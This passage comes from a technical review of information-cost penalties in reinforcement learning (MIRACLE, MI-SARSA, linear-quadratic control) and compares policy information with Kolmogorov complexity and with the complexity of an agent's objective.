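The same grid shows the benefit of learning the reference. The agent received 9 points for reaching a goal in the bottom left and lost 1 point per step. When the penalty weight was very high, the computed values with a uniform reference matched those of an agent moving at random, while those with a learned reference matched the best policy that ignores the state. An agent can mix left and down moves without any information about its position, and it reaches the goal far sooner than one that moves at random.

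### Penalties that fade during training

The first deep-learning versions used the information cost mainly to improve exploration, in which the agent tries actions whose results it doesn't yet know. Grau-Moya and colleagues added this cost to soft Q-learning, a method with an entropy bonus, because the bonus can hurt performance in tasks like the corridor. Their agent usually took the action it rated highest, but explored by drawing an action from the learned P(a) instead of choosing uniformly, so an agent exploring the corridor would mostly keep going right. On Atari games, the method with the learned P(a) did significantly better than ordinary soft Q-learning.

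Malloy and colleagues point out that this program reduces the penalty as training goes on. Its finished policy may therefore use as much information as one trained without a penalty. The Atari results are evidence that the penalty can help an agent learn, but they don't show that the agent ends up with a simpler policy.

In *Guided Policy Exploration for Markov Decision Processes using an Uncertainty-Based Value-of-Information Criterion* (2018), Sledge, Emigh and Príncipe also loosened the information limit during training. With few bits, the agent has to treat many states alike, so it can search quickly through a small set of coarse policies. Allowing more bits later lets it refine the good ones. The method decides when to allow more by measuring how much the policy is still changing. On a simplified version of the arcade game Centipede and on Crossy Road, in which the player crosses busy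 roads, the agent found better policies in fewer episodes than it did with random exploration. However, the agent also sought out situations whose outcomes it predicted badly, so the information limit may not account for all of the improvement.

### MIRACLE on simulated robots

Leibfried and Grau-Moya extended the approach to continuous actions in an algorithm called MIRACLE. If we treat P(a) as a prior belief about which actions are useful, and reward as evidence, the best policy is the updated belief. Learning P(a) then means fitting the prior to the data instead of choosing it in advance. That often improves such models in statistics, so they expected MIRACLE to perform well.

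The experiments compared MIRACLE with soft actor-critic, a widely used method that in effect fixes the reference as uniform. The two programs were otherwise identical, and both used a β of 10. They were tested on eight tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, ranging from balancing a pendulum to walking with a humanoid body, with ten training runs each. MIRACLE consistently earned more reward than soft actor-critic on the simpler bodies. Results on the more complicated bodies were mixed, with the largest improvement on a four-legged robot called Ant.

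In one of the ten Ant runs, performance began to fall sharply after 800,000 to 900,000 steps. Leibfried and Grau-Moya also report the best score each method had reached so far in training, and by that measure MIRACLE was clearly better on five of the eight tasks. But a best-so-far score can never go down, so it does not show drops like this one. They add that the penalty may not always help, because it favors actions close to the agent's past actions. They compared the methods on reward and did not report how much information the finished policies used.

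### Keeping the penalty to improve generalization

Malloy and colleagues kept the penalty at full strength throughout training because they wanted the finished policy to be simple. They expected simple policies to generalize better, since a penalized agent has less reason to take very different actions in similar states for a tiny gain in reward. Their capacity-limited actor-critic can adjust the penalty weight automatically until the policy reaches a chosen number of bits, so nobody has to reset the weight when the scale of the rewards changes.

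Their first test was a chain of five states. In each state, the agent chose a number between 0 and 1, and its chance of moving on depended on how far this number was from a hidden value. Every 50,000 steps, the researchers drew new hidden values from the same distribution, with a mean of 0.29 and a standard deviation of about 0.08. Just after a change, the capacity-limited agents did worse than the others, but they improved quickly and came close to the best possible performance. They outperformed both soft actor-critic and a version of the same program with a fading penalty.

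The researchers designed this task to bring out the differences between the methods. Because the hidden values were always near 0.29, an agent that had learned to prefer numbers around 0.29 had a good starting point after every change. The result shows that a learned P(a) helps when the same actions remain useful, but gives little evidence about whether it helps when different actions become useful.

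The second test used two simulated robots, a double pendulum and an Ant. After training, the researchers changed the friction, mass, applied force and gravity by up to 5 percent, and then by 5 to 10 percent. The capacity-limited agents kept their high performance, while the other two methods lost much of theirs. The difference was clearer for the Ant.

The comparison was fair in one important respect, because the researchers chose each method's settings on the unchanged robots and kept them for the altered ones. But they trained only 8 Ant agents and 20 pendulum agents, and the changes were small. The program with a fading penalty was also their own variant, so its poor results may not apply to the program Grau-Moya and colleagues built.

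### MI-SARSA

According to Wu and Sims's survey of related work, later researchers applied similar penalties to exploration, learning from a fixed set of recorded experience, and learning without external rewards. In September 2026, Wu and Sims returned to small tasks with a table of states with their own algorithm, MI-SARSA. They offer it as a model of how people and animals with limited attention and memory might learn, and acknowledge that the information penalty is not new.

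SARSA is a standard learning rule named after the sequence it uses: state, action, reward, next state, next action. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the future reward from each action, and after each step moves it a little toward

reward + γQ(s′,a′),

where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next. MI-SARSA replaces the reward with the adjusted reward and tracks P(a) with a running average of recent actions. It chooses actions by softmax, with 1/τ in place of β, where the temperature τ sets how random the choices are.

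This rule doesn't quite lead to the frontier. Let w be the penalty weight and let r(s,a) be the average reward in a one-step task. If learning settles, the policy satisfies

π(a|s) ∝ P(a)^(w/(w+τ)) · exp(r(s,a)/(w+τ)).

That is the best policy for an agent that is penalized w per nat of policy information and also receives an entropy bonus of τ per nat. The bonus matters most when the penalty is strong. In the earlier task with three states and two actions, the best policy that ignores the state always takes action 1 and is right 66.7 percent of the time. With τ = 1 and a very high penalty weight, an MI-SARSA agent takes action 1 only 58 percent of the time and is right 53 percent of the time.

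Wu and Sims tested MI-SARSA on the lake and cliff tasks mentioned earlier, Frozen Lake and Cliff Walking. Frozen Lake is an 8 × 8 grid where the agent gains 10 points for reaching the goal and loses 10 for falling into a hole. Cliff Walking is a 4 × 12 grid where the agent loses 100 points for stepping off the cliff. In both tasks, the agent also loses 1 point per step. Wu and Sims varied the penalty weight, β, from 0 to 5. For each value, they trained 50 agents for 1,000 episodes and then evaluated them for another 100.

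In both tasks, agents with higher policy complexity earned more reward, and a stronger penalty reduced both complexity and reward. This confirms that the penalty works as intended in tasks with many steps. Wu and Sims did not compare the curve of reward against complexity with a computed frontier, so the results aren't evidence that the agents reached the best trade-off. The randomness of the softmax rule may have caused some of the loss of reward at low complexity.

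Wu and Sims then tested how well the agents adapt. Each agent went through 20 versions of a task, with 100 episodes in each. The versions differed in the positions of the holes in Frozen Lake and of three monsters that ended the episode in Cliff Walking. To measure the effect of a change, they subtracted the average return in the last 20 episodes of one version from the average in the first 20 episodes of the next. They did this for 51 penalty weights, with 50 agents for each.

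With a weak penalty, returns fell sharply after each change. As the penalty grew, the difference in returns moved toward zero, and it became positive for very strong penalties. Wu and Sims caution that a positive difference need not mean that anything useful carried over. Heavily penalized agents learn slowly, so they may just have been improving throughout. In both tasks, the return at the end of each version also fell steadily as the penalty increased.

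Wu and Sims call this a trade-off between reward and robustness, but an agent with a smaller drop in return can still perform worse after a change. Suppose that one agent's return falls from 0 to −10 when the holes move, and a penalized agent's return falls from −12 to −14. The penalized agent has the smaller drop, but its return is lower both before and after the move. To show that a penalty helps an agent cope with change, we would need to compare the agents' returns in the first episodes after each change.

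The results also differ from those on the five-state chain, where the penalized agents did worse just after a change but later came close to the best possible performance. This may be because the versions of the chain task had more in common. One narrow range of actions was always good on the chain, while a safe path around holes requires different moves in different places, and those places change.

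### When the best policy ignores the state

The 2019 convergence proof holds the state frequencies fixed, but a controller is useful because it changes which states occur. Two papers from Kyoto University study controllers that change these frequencies in linear systems, where the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the control input, plus Gaussian noise. The cost is quadratic, so doubling an error quadruples the cost. Engineers have studied this setting for decades because it often allows exact solutions.

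*Mutual Information Optimal Control of Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (Enami and Kashima, 2025) derives exact formulas for the two alternating updates, assuming that the reference distribution is Gaussian. For a fixed reference, the best policy is a Gaussian whose mean depends linearly on the state. For a fixed policy, the best reference at each time step is the distribution of the policy's control inputs, averaged over states. Neither update can raise the total cost, so the cost always converges.

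The policy may take much longer to converge than the cost. In an example with 50 time steps, the cost had nearly converged after about a dozen rounds. But with a penalty weight of 4, the state still fluctuated visibly more under the policy after 20 rounds than under the policy after 100,000 rounds, although the two policies had almost the same cost. Enami and Kashima recommend stopping only when the policy stops changing.

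In this example, the system was unstable in one direction, so small deviations grew unless the controller corrected them. With the penalty weight at 4, the controller largely stopped correcting them, and the final states were spread out along a line with a slope of 1.35, close to the unstable direction's slope of 1.37.

*On Policy Stochasticity in Mutual Information Optimal Control of Linear Systems* (Enami and Kashima, 2025) examines how the penalty weight ε affects the best policy. In a one-step example that shows the pattern, an agent chooses a number u to match a target x, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1, and the cost is ½(u − x)². The table compares an information penalty with an entropy bonus of the same weight.

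| Weight ε | Information penalty: average u | Noise variance | Bits | Entropy bonus: average u | Noise variance | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75x | 0.19 | 1.00 | x | 0.25 | 1.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.5x | 0.25 | 0.50 | x | 0.5 | 0.79 |
| 0.75 | 0.25x | 0.19 | 0.21 | x | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | x | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | x | 2 | 0.29 |

With an entropy bonus, the agent always aims at the target, and a higher weight only adds noise. A higher weight on an information penalty instead makes the agent respond less to the target. The noise first increases and then decreases, and from ε = 1 the agent always chooses zero, because noise would lower its reward without reducing the information it uses. The task with three states and two actions had a similar threshold, below which the best policy ignored the state.

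Enami and Kashima prove that the same happens in systems with many steps and several control inputs. If the penalty weight is small enough and the system meets some further conditions, the best policy is random and depends on the state. If the weight is large enough, the best policy is deterministic and ignores the state. This is true even for an unstable system, which the agent then allows to drift.

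At intermediate weights, the policy can respond to the state in only some directions of control. Each direction has a number λ, which equals 1/ε in the table's example. If λ is above 1, control in that direction is random and carries ½ log₂ λ bits about the state. Otherwise, it is constant. The λ values depend on the best policy, so we can't use them to predict it. The conditions we can check in advance are very conservative. In an example with five time steps, a weight of 0.000001 met the condition for a random policy and a weight of 10,000 met the condition for one that ignores the state, but weights of 1 and 100 met neither.

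If the reference starts with no randomness in some direction, the alternating updates never use that direction, just as ordinary Blahut-Arimoto never uses an action that starts with zero probability. Starting with some randomness in every direction avoids this problem when the penalty is small enough. Even then, the proof shows only that the method approaches policies that neither update can improve, which may not be the best ones.

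The results also matter for privacy. If an eavesdropper can see an agent's control inputs but not its state, policy information measures how much each input reveals about the current state. Strengthening the penalty never increases the total information that the best policy leaks over all time steps.

### Behavior and learned objectives

The penalty directly reduces how much actions depend on states. Wu and Sims measured this effect, and Enami and Kashima proved it for linear systems. None of the experiments above tested whether the penalty also leads an agent to learn a simpler objective. They measured reward, policy complexity and performance in altered environments.

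Good performance in an altered environment doesn't establish what an agent's objective is. An Ant that keeps walking when gravity changes may have the same objective as one that falls over, but move in a way that depends less on exact joint positions. We can't infer the objective from the learned values either. In MI-SARSA, Q(s,a) combines future reward with future information penalties, so it changes with the penalty weight even if the task's rewards stay the same.

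Researchers could test this directly by training agents with and without the penalty on a task where two objectives earn the same reward, such as reaching the exit and reaching the green lamp that usually marks it. They would then move the lamp and record where each agent went.

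## How the measure differs from the shortest description of a policy

An information penalty makes actions depend less on the state, but it doesn't necessarily make the policy easier to write down. A policy's algorithmic complexity, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that reproduces its whole state-to-action mapping. Policy information is also measured in bits, but a policy can have high policy information and a very short program, or low policy information and a very long one.

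### The shortest program

*Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) defines the algorithmic complexity K(x) of a binary string x as the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short program can print 1 a million times. The results of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because there is no pattern to exploit, so the program has to contain the results.

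The definition extends to functions, where the program must give the right output for every input. For a policy, the program takes a state and an action and computes π(a|s) to any requested precision. If the policy is deterministic, the program only has to output the action for a given state.

The length of the shortest description depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. Any general-purpose language can run a translator for any other, so changing the language adds at most the translator's length, which is the same for every object. This guarantee is of little use for a small policy, because the translator can be much longer than the policy's program. Grünwald and Vitányi therefore stress that the theory is about how complexity grows as objects get larger, and that the exact value for one object means little.

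No program can calculate K(x) for every string x. Suppose one could. We could build it into a larger program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one with a complexity of at least a million bits. If this larger program were 10,000 bits long, it would print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. The same argument works if the original program is longer, because we can replace the million with a larger number, which takes only a few more digits to write.

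We can still find upper bounds on K by trying programs and keeping the shortest one that works. This is extremely slow, and in general we can't tell whether a shorter working program exists. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* adds that if a function has infinitely many inputs and we can observe only its outputs, we can never finish checking that a candidate program is correct.

### Two mappings with 256 states

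Suppose an agent meets 256 equally frequent states and has 256 actions, both numbered from 0 to 255. Under the identity mapping, it always takes the action with the same number as the state. In Python, this rule is `lambda s: s`, which is 11 characters, or 88 bits. A one-to-one mapping drawn at random also gives each state its own action, but the pairs follow no pattern. Both policies are deterministic and use all the actions equally often, so both have a policy information of log₂ 256 = 8 bits per decision.

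The random mapping almost certainly has no short program. There are 256! one-to-one mappings, or about 2^1684, but fewer than 2^m programs are shorter than m bits, and each program produces at most one mapping. Fewer than one mapping in a thousand can therefore have a program shorter than 1,674 bits. This holds for any programming language, provided we choose the language before drawing the mapping. A program slightly longer than 1,684 bits can always produce the mapping, because it can store the mapping's position in a numbered list of all one-to-one mappings.

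The gap widens as the number of states grows. With 65,536 states and as many actions, both kinds of mapping have a policy information of 16 bits. The identity mapping still needs only the same short program, while a typical random mapping needs one of about 954,000 bits. The choice of programming language can't explain this growing gap, because a translator between two languages has a fixed length.

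The table compares five policies for 256 equally frequent states. Its last column leaves out a small, fixed number of bits for general instructions.

| Policy | Policy information, bits per decision | Typical shortest program |
|---|---|---|
| The same action in every state | 0 | Very short |
| Identity mapping | 8 | Very short |
| Random one-to-one mapping | 8 | About 1,684 bits |
| Identity mapping, but action 0 in a random half of the states that includes state 0 | 4.5 | About 250 bits |
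| "Yes" or "no" drawn at random for each state | About 1 | About 256 bits |

The policy that takes action 0 in half of the states has much lower policy information than the identity mapping but a longer program, because the program must list the exceptions. If both policies earned the same reward, a penalty on policy information would favor the one with the longer program.

A policy with zero policy information can still require a long program. Suppose an agent ignores the state and chooses between two actions with a fixed probability. If that probability has 1,000 binary digits with no pattern, a program that reproduces it exactly needs about 1,000 bits. In practice, nobody could distinguish this agent from one with a rounded probability, so it is reasonable to specify a precision when comparing the program lengths of random policies.

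### Hard questions with short answers

Policy information also does not measure how much computation it takes to choose an action. Suppose an agent sees a chess position and has to say whether White can force a win. It has only two possible answers, so its policy information is at most 1 bit per decision, however long the calculation takes.

Like policy information, algorithmic complexity doesn't measure computing time. A program for the chess question can be short, because it needs only the rules and an instruction to search every possible continuation, but the search would take far too long on any existing computer.

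Policy information also doesn't measure how complex each action is. Grünwald and Vitányi note that a source with only two possible messages conveys at most 1 bit per message, even if each message has enormous algorithmic complexity. An agent that answers every question by reciting one of two long books would have a policy information of at most 1 bit per decision, although its program would have to contain both books.

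### What connects the two notions

Shannon's theory and the theory of algorithmic complexity are closely related, but the connection concerns samples from a distribution. Suppose we draw strings x from a distribution P that some program can calculate. Grünwald and Vitányi give the result

H(P) ≤ average of K(x) ≤ H(P) + K(P) + constant.

If a distribution is simple, the average length of the shortest description of a sample from it is close to the distribution's entropy. For example, 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 30 percent of the time have an entropy of 881 bits, and the shortest program that prints the results is only slightly longer on average.

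A similar result holds for mutual information. The algorithmic mutual information of two strings is K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y), the number of bits we save by describing them together instead of separately. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* proves that its average is at most K(P) below the ordinary mutual information and at most 2K(P) above it, apart from constants.

The two 256-state mappings illustrate this result for policies. Suppose we record n decisions, with the states in random order. The list of states takes about 8n bits to describe, and so does the list of actions. With the identity mapping, both lists together still take about 8n bits, because the actions repeat the states. With the random mapping, they take about 8n + 1,684 bits once nearly every state has occurred, because the description must also include the mapping. The shared information is therefore about 8n bits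 for the identity mapping and 8n − 1,684 bits for the random one.

| Decisions recorded | Identity mapping, shared bits per decision | Random mapping, shared bits per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.00 | 6.32 |
| 10,000 | 8.00 | 7.83 |
| 100,000 | 8.00 | 7.98 |

The mapping has to be described only once. As the record gets longer, the length of this description makes less difference per decision, and both values approach the policy information of 8 bits. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* also proves that the error term K(P) disappears if the distribution is given. Policy information thus measures what remains to be communicated about each decision when both sides already know the policy. It does not limit how long the description of the policy itself can be.

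### Why people confuse them

One common argument for policy compression is that an agent has to represent its policy as a program in some language, and a shorter program takes up less memory. The coding theorem is then used to measure this length. However, the theorem applies to the length of the message for each decision, not the length of the stored rule, and "the bits needed to encode a policy" can mean either.

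In simple laboratory tasks, policy information and description length usually rise together, so their effects are hard to separate. If each image has its own key and the pairs follow no pattern, the maximum policy information for two, four and six images is 1, 2 and 2.58 bits, while listing the correct pairs takes 1, 4.6 and 9.5 bits. When people find six images harder than two, it is impossible to tell from the number of images alone whether the difficulty lies in using the mapping or in remembering it.

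An experiment could separate the effects of policy information and description length by keeping policy information fixed. One group could learn to press six keys from left to right for the numerals 1 to 6, while another group learns a scrambled mapping. Both mappings have the same reward-complexity frontier, so policy information can't explain any difference in performance. The experimenters would also have to control for familiarity, since people already associate the numerals with a left-to-right order.

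### Program length as a measure of difficulty

In *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, Hernández-Orallo (2013) uses program length to measure how hard a task is. He wanted a measure that could help in designing tests for people, animals and machines without first giving the tests to a large population. His simplest version defines a task's difficulty as the algorithmic complexity of the shortest policy that earns the highest possible reward.

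He measures the policy instead of the actions it produces because their shortest descriptions can differ greatly in length. Suppose a task shows an agent a patternless series of digits and rewards it for copying them. The sequence of correct actions has no short description, but the policy is the identity mapping again, and its description is just "copy the input."

Hernández-Orallo proves that the shortest program for a best policy can't be much longer than a description of the task and the number of steps, because a program can contain that description and try every option. A task with a short description therefore always has a best policy with a short program, although the program may take impossibly long to run, as in chess. The converse is false, because a task with a very long description may have a simple best policy.

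He recommends looking at the rewards available at every program length, because the best policy may be only slightly better than a much simpler one. In one of his examples, the best policy has a complexity of 30, but some policies with a complexity of 14 do almost as well. The highest reward at each length forms a curve much like the reward-complexity frontier, with program length in place of policy information.

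The curve of accuracy against policy information can look quite different from the curve of accuracy against program length. Suppose a task has 256 states, each with its own correct action. Being right half the time takes at least 3.0 bits of policy information per decision, whether the correct mapping is the identity or a random one. A very short program can implement the identity mapping with perfect accuracy. For the random mapping, a program of about 970 bits can list the correct actions for 128 states, which is enough to be right half the time, and perfect accuracy typically takes about 1,684 bits.

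Since algorithmic complexity is uncomputable, Hernández-Orallo approximates it by writing policies in a small programming language and compressing the programs. The results depend on the language and the compressor, so they are most useful for comparing policies written in the same language.

### Compressible sequences of actions

*Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* instead rewards agents for action sequences that are easy to compress. One version uses LZ4, a standard file-compression program, and penalizes an action less if adding it to the recent actions makes the compressed file only slightly longer. In most of eight simulated control tasks, this agent learned faster than both soft actor-critic and MIRACLE.

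A compressible action sequence doesn't imply a short program for the policy, because compressibility also depends on the environment. If the 256 states always arrive in the same order, even the random mapping produces a sequence that repeats every 256 decisions, so a long record of it compresses very well. If the states arrive in random order, neither mapping produces a compressible sequence.

The average log ratio between a policy and a learned model that predicts each action from earlier ones also differs from policy information, I(S;A). The paper trains a second version with such a model and describes this ratio as an upper bound on I(S;A). The bound holds for a model that ignores the past, but not for sequence models in general. For the agent that alternates between left and right, the log ratio with a good sequence model falls to zero after the first move, but the agent's policy information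 is still 1 bit per decision.

### Policy information capacity

In *Policy Information Capacity*, Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021) define the measure of that name as the mutual information between a network's parameters and its return, the total reward in an episode. Despite the name, they intended it to measure how easy a task is, not how complex a policy is. To estimate it, they run an untrained network with many random sets of parameters, using each set for several episodes, and compare the spread of all the returns with the spread for a single set.

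If half of the parameter sets always earned 0 points and the other half always earned 10, the policy information capacity would be 1 bit. It would be zero if every set produced the same mixture of returns, or for any single trained network, because its parameters don't vary. A variant replaces the return with a variable that indicates whether the agent behaved optimally. Furuta and colleagues found that this variant in particular correlated well with how successfully standard programs solved a range of tasks.

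*Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks* (Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra, 2026) tested policy information capacity and its variant on simulated robot arms reaching for a target. When the reward depended on the distance to the target, policy information capacity was 4.20 for an arm with two links and 4.01 and 4.15 for two arms with one link. It therefore ranked the two-link arm as the easiest, although trained agents found it the hardest. The variant also rated the two-link task as easier when the agent was rewarded only for reaching the target, but standard soft actor-critic could not learn that version.

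Nkhumise and colleagues suggest that randomly chosen parameters seldom produce a good policy, and that neither measure accounts for how an agent explores and improves during training. They did not establish which of these caused the wrong rankings. The measures ranked the three arms correctly when agents were rewarded only for reaching the target.

### When to use each measure

Policy information is more practical than program length because it doesn't depend on a programming language and we can calculate it exactly for a known policy or estimate it from data. We can only approximate algorithmic complexity, for example by the size of a compressed file. Grünwald and Vitányi note that compressors such as gzip approximate K well for most strings of interest but can miss simple patterns.

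For example, suppose we list the identity mapping's 256 actions in order, using one byte for each. Gzip saves space by finding repeated sequences and giving shorter codes to common bytes. Every byte occurs exactly once in this list, so gzip can't shorten it, and does no better than with a random mapping. If we list the difference between each action and its state instead, the identity mapping becomes a string of zeros, which gzip compresses easily. Compressing a policy to a small file shows that it has a short description, but failing to do so doesn't rule one out, because the compressor may have missed the pattern.

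Policy information also depends on which states the agent encounters, so responses to states that never occur don't affect it, though they can make a program longer. Policy information sets a lower limit on communication and memory traffic. With either 256-state mapping, an agent that has no other information about the state must receive an average of at least 8 bits per decision, however short its program is.

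| Question | Measure | Identity mapping | Random mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much information about the state must reach the point where the agent chooses? | Policy information | 8 bits per decision | 8 bits per decision |
| How much must someone store or send to specify the whole policy? | Algorithmic complexity | Very short program | About 1,684 bits |
| How much work does a decision take? | Computing time | Copying a number | Looking up an entry |
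| How regular is the agent's behavior over time? | Compressibility of the action sequence | Depends on the order of the states | Depends on the order of the states |

Program length is also a better guide than mutual information to how much an agent has to learn. An agent learning the random mapping must see the correct action for 255 of the 256 states, and can then work out the last by elimination. An agent that tries short rules first could guess the identity mapping after a few examples.

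## Whether a low-information policy indicates a simple objective

Policy information and program length both describe behavior. To infer a simple objective from low policy information, we have to assume that an agent whose actions hardly depend on the state probably has a simple objective. A corridor is enough to test this assumption in both directions.

### Three objectives in a corridor

Suppose an agent in a corridor of 1,001 positions moves one position left or right at each step, and the state is its position. If the agent's objective is to reach the right end, the best policy is to go right everywhere, which has 0 bits of policy information.

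Now suppose the goal is in the middle. This objective is just as easy to describe, but the agent must go right from one half of the corridor and left from the other. If its starting positions are spread evenly over both sides, it makes each move equally often, so its policy information is 1 bit per decision. If it made most of its decisions on one side, the value would be lower.

A third objective removes the goal and instead rewards the agent at every step according to its position. The reward rises from left to right in 1,000 irregular increments, each a patternless 20-bit number, so describing the objective takes about 20,000 bits. Going right is still best everywhere, because it always puts the agent in the highest-reward position it could have reached by then. The policy information is therefore 0 bits again.

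| Objective | Length of description | Best policy | Policy information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the right end | A few words | Always right | 0 bits |
| Reach the middle | A few words | Toward the middle | 1 bit |
| Collect pay that rises irregularly to the right | About 20,000 bits | Always right | 0 bits |

An observer who ranked these objectives by policy information would put the longest one level with one of the shortest, and below the other.

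### How the environment adds detail

The best policy depends on the environment as well as the objective. Suppose a screen shows a number from 0 to 255, each equally often, and an agent presses one of 256 buttons, each of which lights a different lamp. The wiring may be straight, so that each button lights the lamp with its own number, or scrambled without any pattern. The objective may be to light the lamp with the number on the screen, or to follow a patternless list that names a different lamp for each number.

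| Wiring | Objective | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | Match the number | Identity mapping |
| Scrambled | Match the number | Patternless mapping |
| Straight | Follow a patternless list | Patternless mapping |
| Scrambled | Follow a list that happens to fit the wiring | Identity mapping |

The policy information is 8 bits per decision in every row, so it doesn't identify the objective, and neither does program length. With suitable lists, the second and third agents press the same buttons, although one has an objective of a few words and the other typically has one of about 1,684 bits. Designers often build controls like those in the last row. If they give a complicated result its own button, the policy for getting that result becomes very short.

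Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, argue that objectives are often simpler than the policies that serve them. In an example they borrow from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a friend drives a visitor to the airport in a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict the turns but can predict where the car will end up. Michaud and colleagues expect policies to grow more complicated as agents become more capable, while human objectives stay about as complicated as they are now.

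A simple policy does not guarantee a simple objective. Michaud and colleagues argue that objectives tend to be simpler than policies, but they support this with an example rather than measurements, and the corridor with irregular rewards is an exception. Their argument also implies that high policy complexity is a poor sign of a complicated objective, since a capable agent with a simple objective may need a very detailed policy.

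### Different objectives, same behavior

Even in a known environment, many objectives lead to the same best policy. One way to construct them is potential shaping. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, and replace the reward R for moving from s to s′ with

R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. When we add up the discounted rewards over a long run, each Φ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and these cancel. Only −Φ of the starting state remains. The agent can't influence that term, so the best policy stays the same in every environment. Since Φ can be a patternless table of any length, every simple objective has equivalents that take arbitrarily many bits to write down.

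*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out exactly which reward functions fit a given policy. For an agent that chooses by softmax, two reward functions give the same policy only if they differ by potential shaping and by moving reward among an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward. For an agent that takes only optimal actions, any change to the reward function that keeps the same actions optimal also keeps the policy the same, so many more reward functions fit, including the one with irregular rewards in the corridor. A softmax agent would go right slightly more reliably at some positions in the corridor than at others, and these differences would give some information about the rewards.

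These results assume that an agent with several equally good actions sometimes takes each of them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes that without this assumption, a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any policy.

A defender of the inference could treat reward functions that always lead to the same behavior as one objective, and measure that objective's complexity by its shortest version. This is reasonable, and it makes the extra length from potential shaping irrelevant. It doesn't help with the corridor, because the irregular rewards would affect the agent's behavior in other situations. For example, if the agent had to choose between staying at position 500 forever and a coin toss that would leave it at position 400 or 600, its choice would depend on the exact rewards in the table.

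Michaud and colleagues found a case in which different objectives produced similar behavior. They trained a network to predict the reward in a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal block in one of two corners. The true rule gave a reward when the agent covered the block. The network learned to give a reward whenever no block was visible, which included when the agent covered it. Agents trained on the two rules earned almost the same reward, even in a grid with two goal blocks. But if the grid had contained an object that deleted the blocks, the learned rule would have rewarded the agent for going to it.

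### Information about the environment

A recent theorem measures how much an optimal policy depends on its environment. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider environments with n states and m actions. An environment consists of the probabilities with which each action leads from each state to the others, and they draw these probabilities uniformly from all the possibilities. The agent's reward depends only on the state it is in, and it follows the best deterministic policy without memory. They prove that learning this policy gives exactly

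n log₂ m bits

of information about the environment, for every reward function that is not the same in all states.

The proof relies on a symmetry between policies. For any two policies, we can swap the effects of the two actions they choose in each state where they differ. The second policy then has the same results in the new environment as the first had in the old one, so if the first was best before the swap, the second is best after it. Swapping doesn't change the volume of a set of environments, and ties, such as those between actions with identical effects, have zero volume. Each of the mⁿ policies is therefore best in a share 1/mⁿ of environments, and learning which share contains the true environment gives log₂ mⁿ = n log₂ m bits.

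With 3 states and 2 actions there are 8 policies, and learning which one is best gives 3 bits of information. The result holds whether the agent maximizes discounted reward, average reward or total reward over a fixed number of steps, except in some one-step cases.

This quantity is the mutual information between the whole policy and the environment, which is treated as a random variable. Policy information, I(S;A), is the mutual information between the state and the action within one environment. A policy that takes the same action in every state has an I(S;A) of zero, but under the theorem's assumptions it still provides n log₂ m bits of information about the environment, as every other policy does.

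The theorem can't be used to rank objectives, because n log₂ m is the same for a reward in a single state and for a long irregular table. The proof also shows that each policy has the same probability, 1/mⁿ, of being the best, whatever the reward function. By Bayes' rule, someone who saw the policy but knew nothing about the environment would not learn anything about which reward function the agent was maximizing.

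The theorem also implies that simple goals usually require patternless policies in such environments. Suppose there are 1,000 states and 4 actions, and the objective is to be in state 1 as often as possible. Every policy is equally likely to be the best, so the best one typically has no program much shorter than 2,000 bits. If the states are equally frequent, its policy information is just under the maximum of 2 bits. The probability that the best policy takes the same action in every state is only 4/4^1,000, so seeing such a policy would be strong evidence that the environment was unusually regular.

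Real environments usually have regularities that a uniformly drawn environment lacks. In a corridor, for example, the action "right" has the same effect almost everywhere. Harwood and colleagues extend the result to other distributions, but only if relabelling the actions leaves the distribution unchanged. They also assume that the agent is exactly optimal and sees the full state.

### What a short policy allows us to infer

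Harwood and colleagues hope to prove a similar result with algorithmic information. A simpler relation follows from Hernández-Orallo's argument that a best policy can't need a much longer program than its task, if we split the task into an objective, R, and an environment, E. Let p be the planner, meaning the procedure that turns an objective and an environment into a policy. We can build a program for the policy π by joining the shortest programs for R, E and p, and adding a fixed instruction to run the planner on the other two. If each program marks its own end, this gives

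K(π) ≤ K(R) + K(E) + K(p) + constant.

The planner's program can be short, since it may just try every policy. Rearranging the inequality gives a lower limit on the objective:

K(R) ≥ K(π) − K(E) − K(p) − constant.

If a policy takes many bits to describe, but its environment and planner take few, its objective must therefore be complicated. If the patternless policy for the lamps takes 1,684 bits, and the straight wiring, the planner and the fixed instruction together take 300, the objective takes at least 1,384 bits. With scrambled wiring, the environment alone takes about 1,684 bits, so the lower bound is negative and doesn't constrain the objective.

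The inequality gives no upper limit on K(R), so it cannot show that a short policy has a simple objective. We can show only that some simple objective fits the policy. For example, we can define a reward of 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else, which takes only slightly longer to describe than the policy itself. For the agent that always goes right, this objective would be "move right," though the agent may still be pursuing the 20,000-bit pay table.

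Policy information can sometimes tell us that a policy is short. Suppose the policy is deterministic and its n states are equally frequent. We can describe it by listing how often each of the m actions occurs, and then identifying the right mapping among all those with the same counts. There are at most 2^(n × I(S;A)) of these, so

K(π) ≤ n × I(S;A) + m log₂(n + 1) + a small overhead.

The earlier agent has a hundred states and makes an exception in only one of them. Its policy information is 0.08 bits, and the formula limits the length of its policy to about 21 bits plus the overhead. With a million states and the same policy information, the limit is about 80,000 bits. Low policy information per decision therefore guarantees a short policy only when there are few states, and even then it guarantees only that some simple objective would fit the policy.

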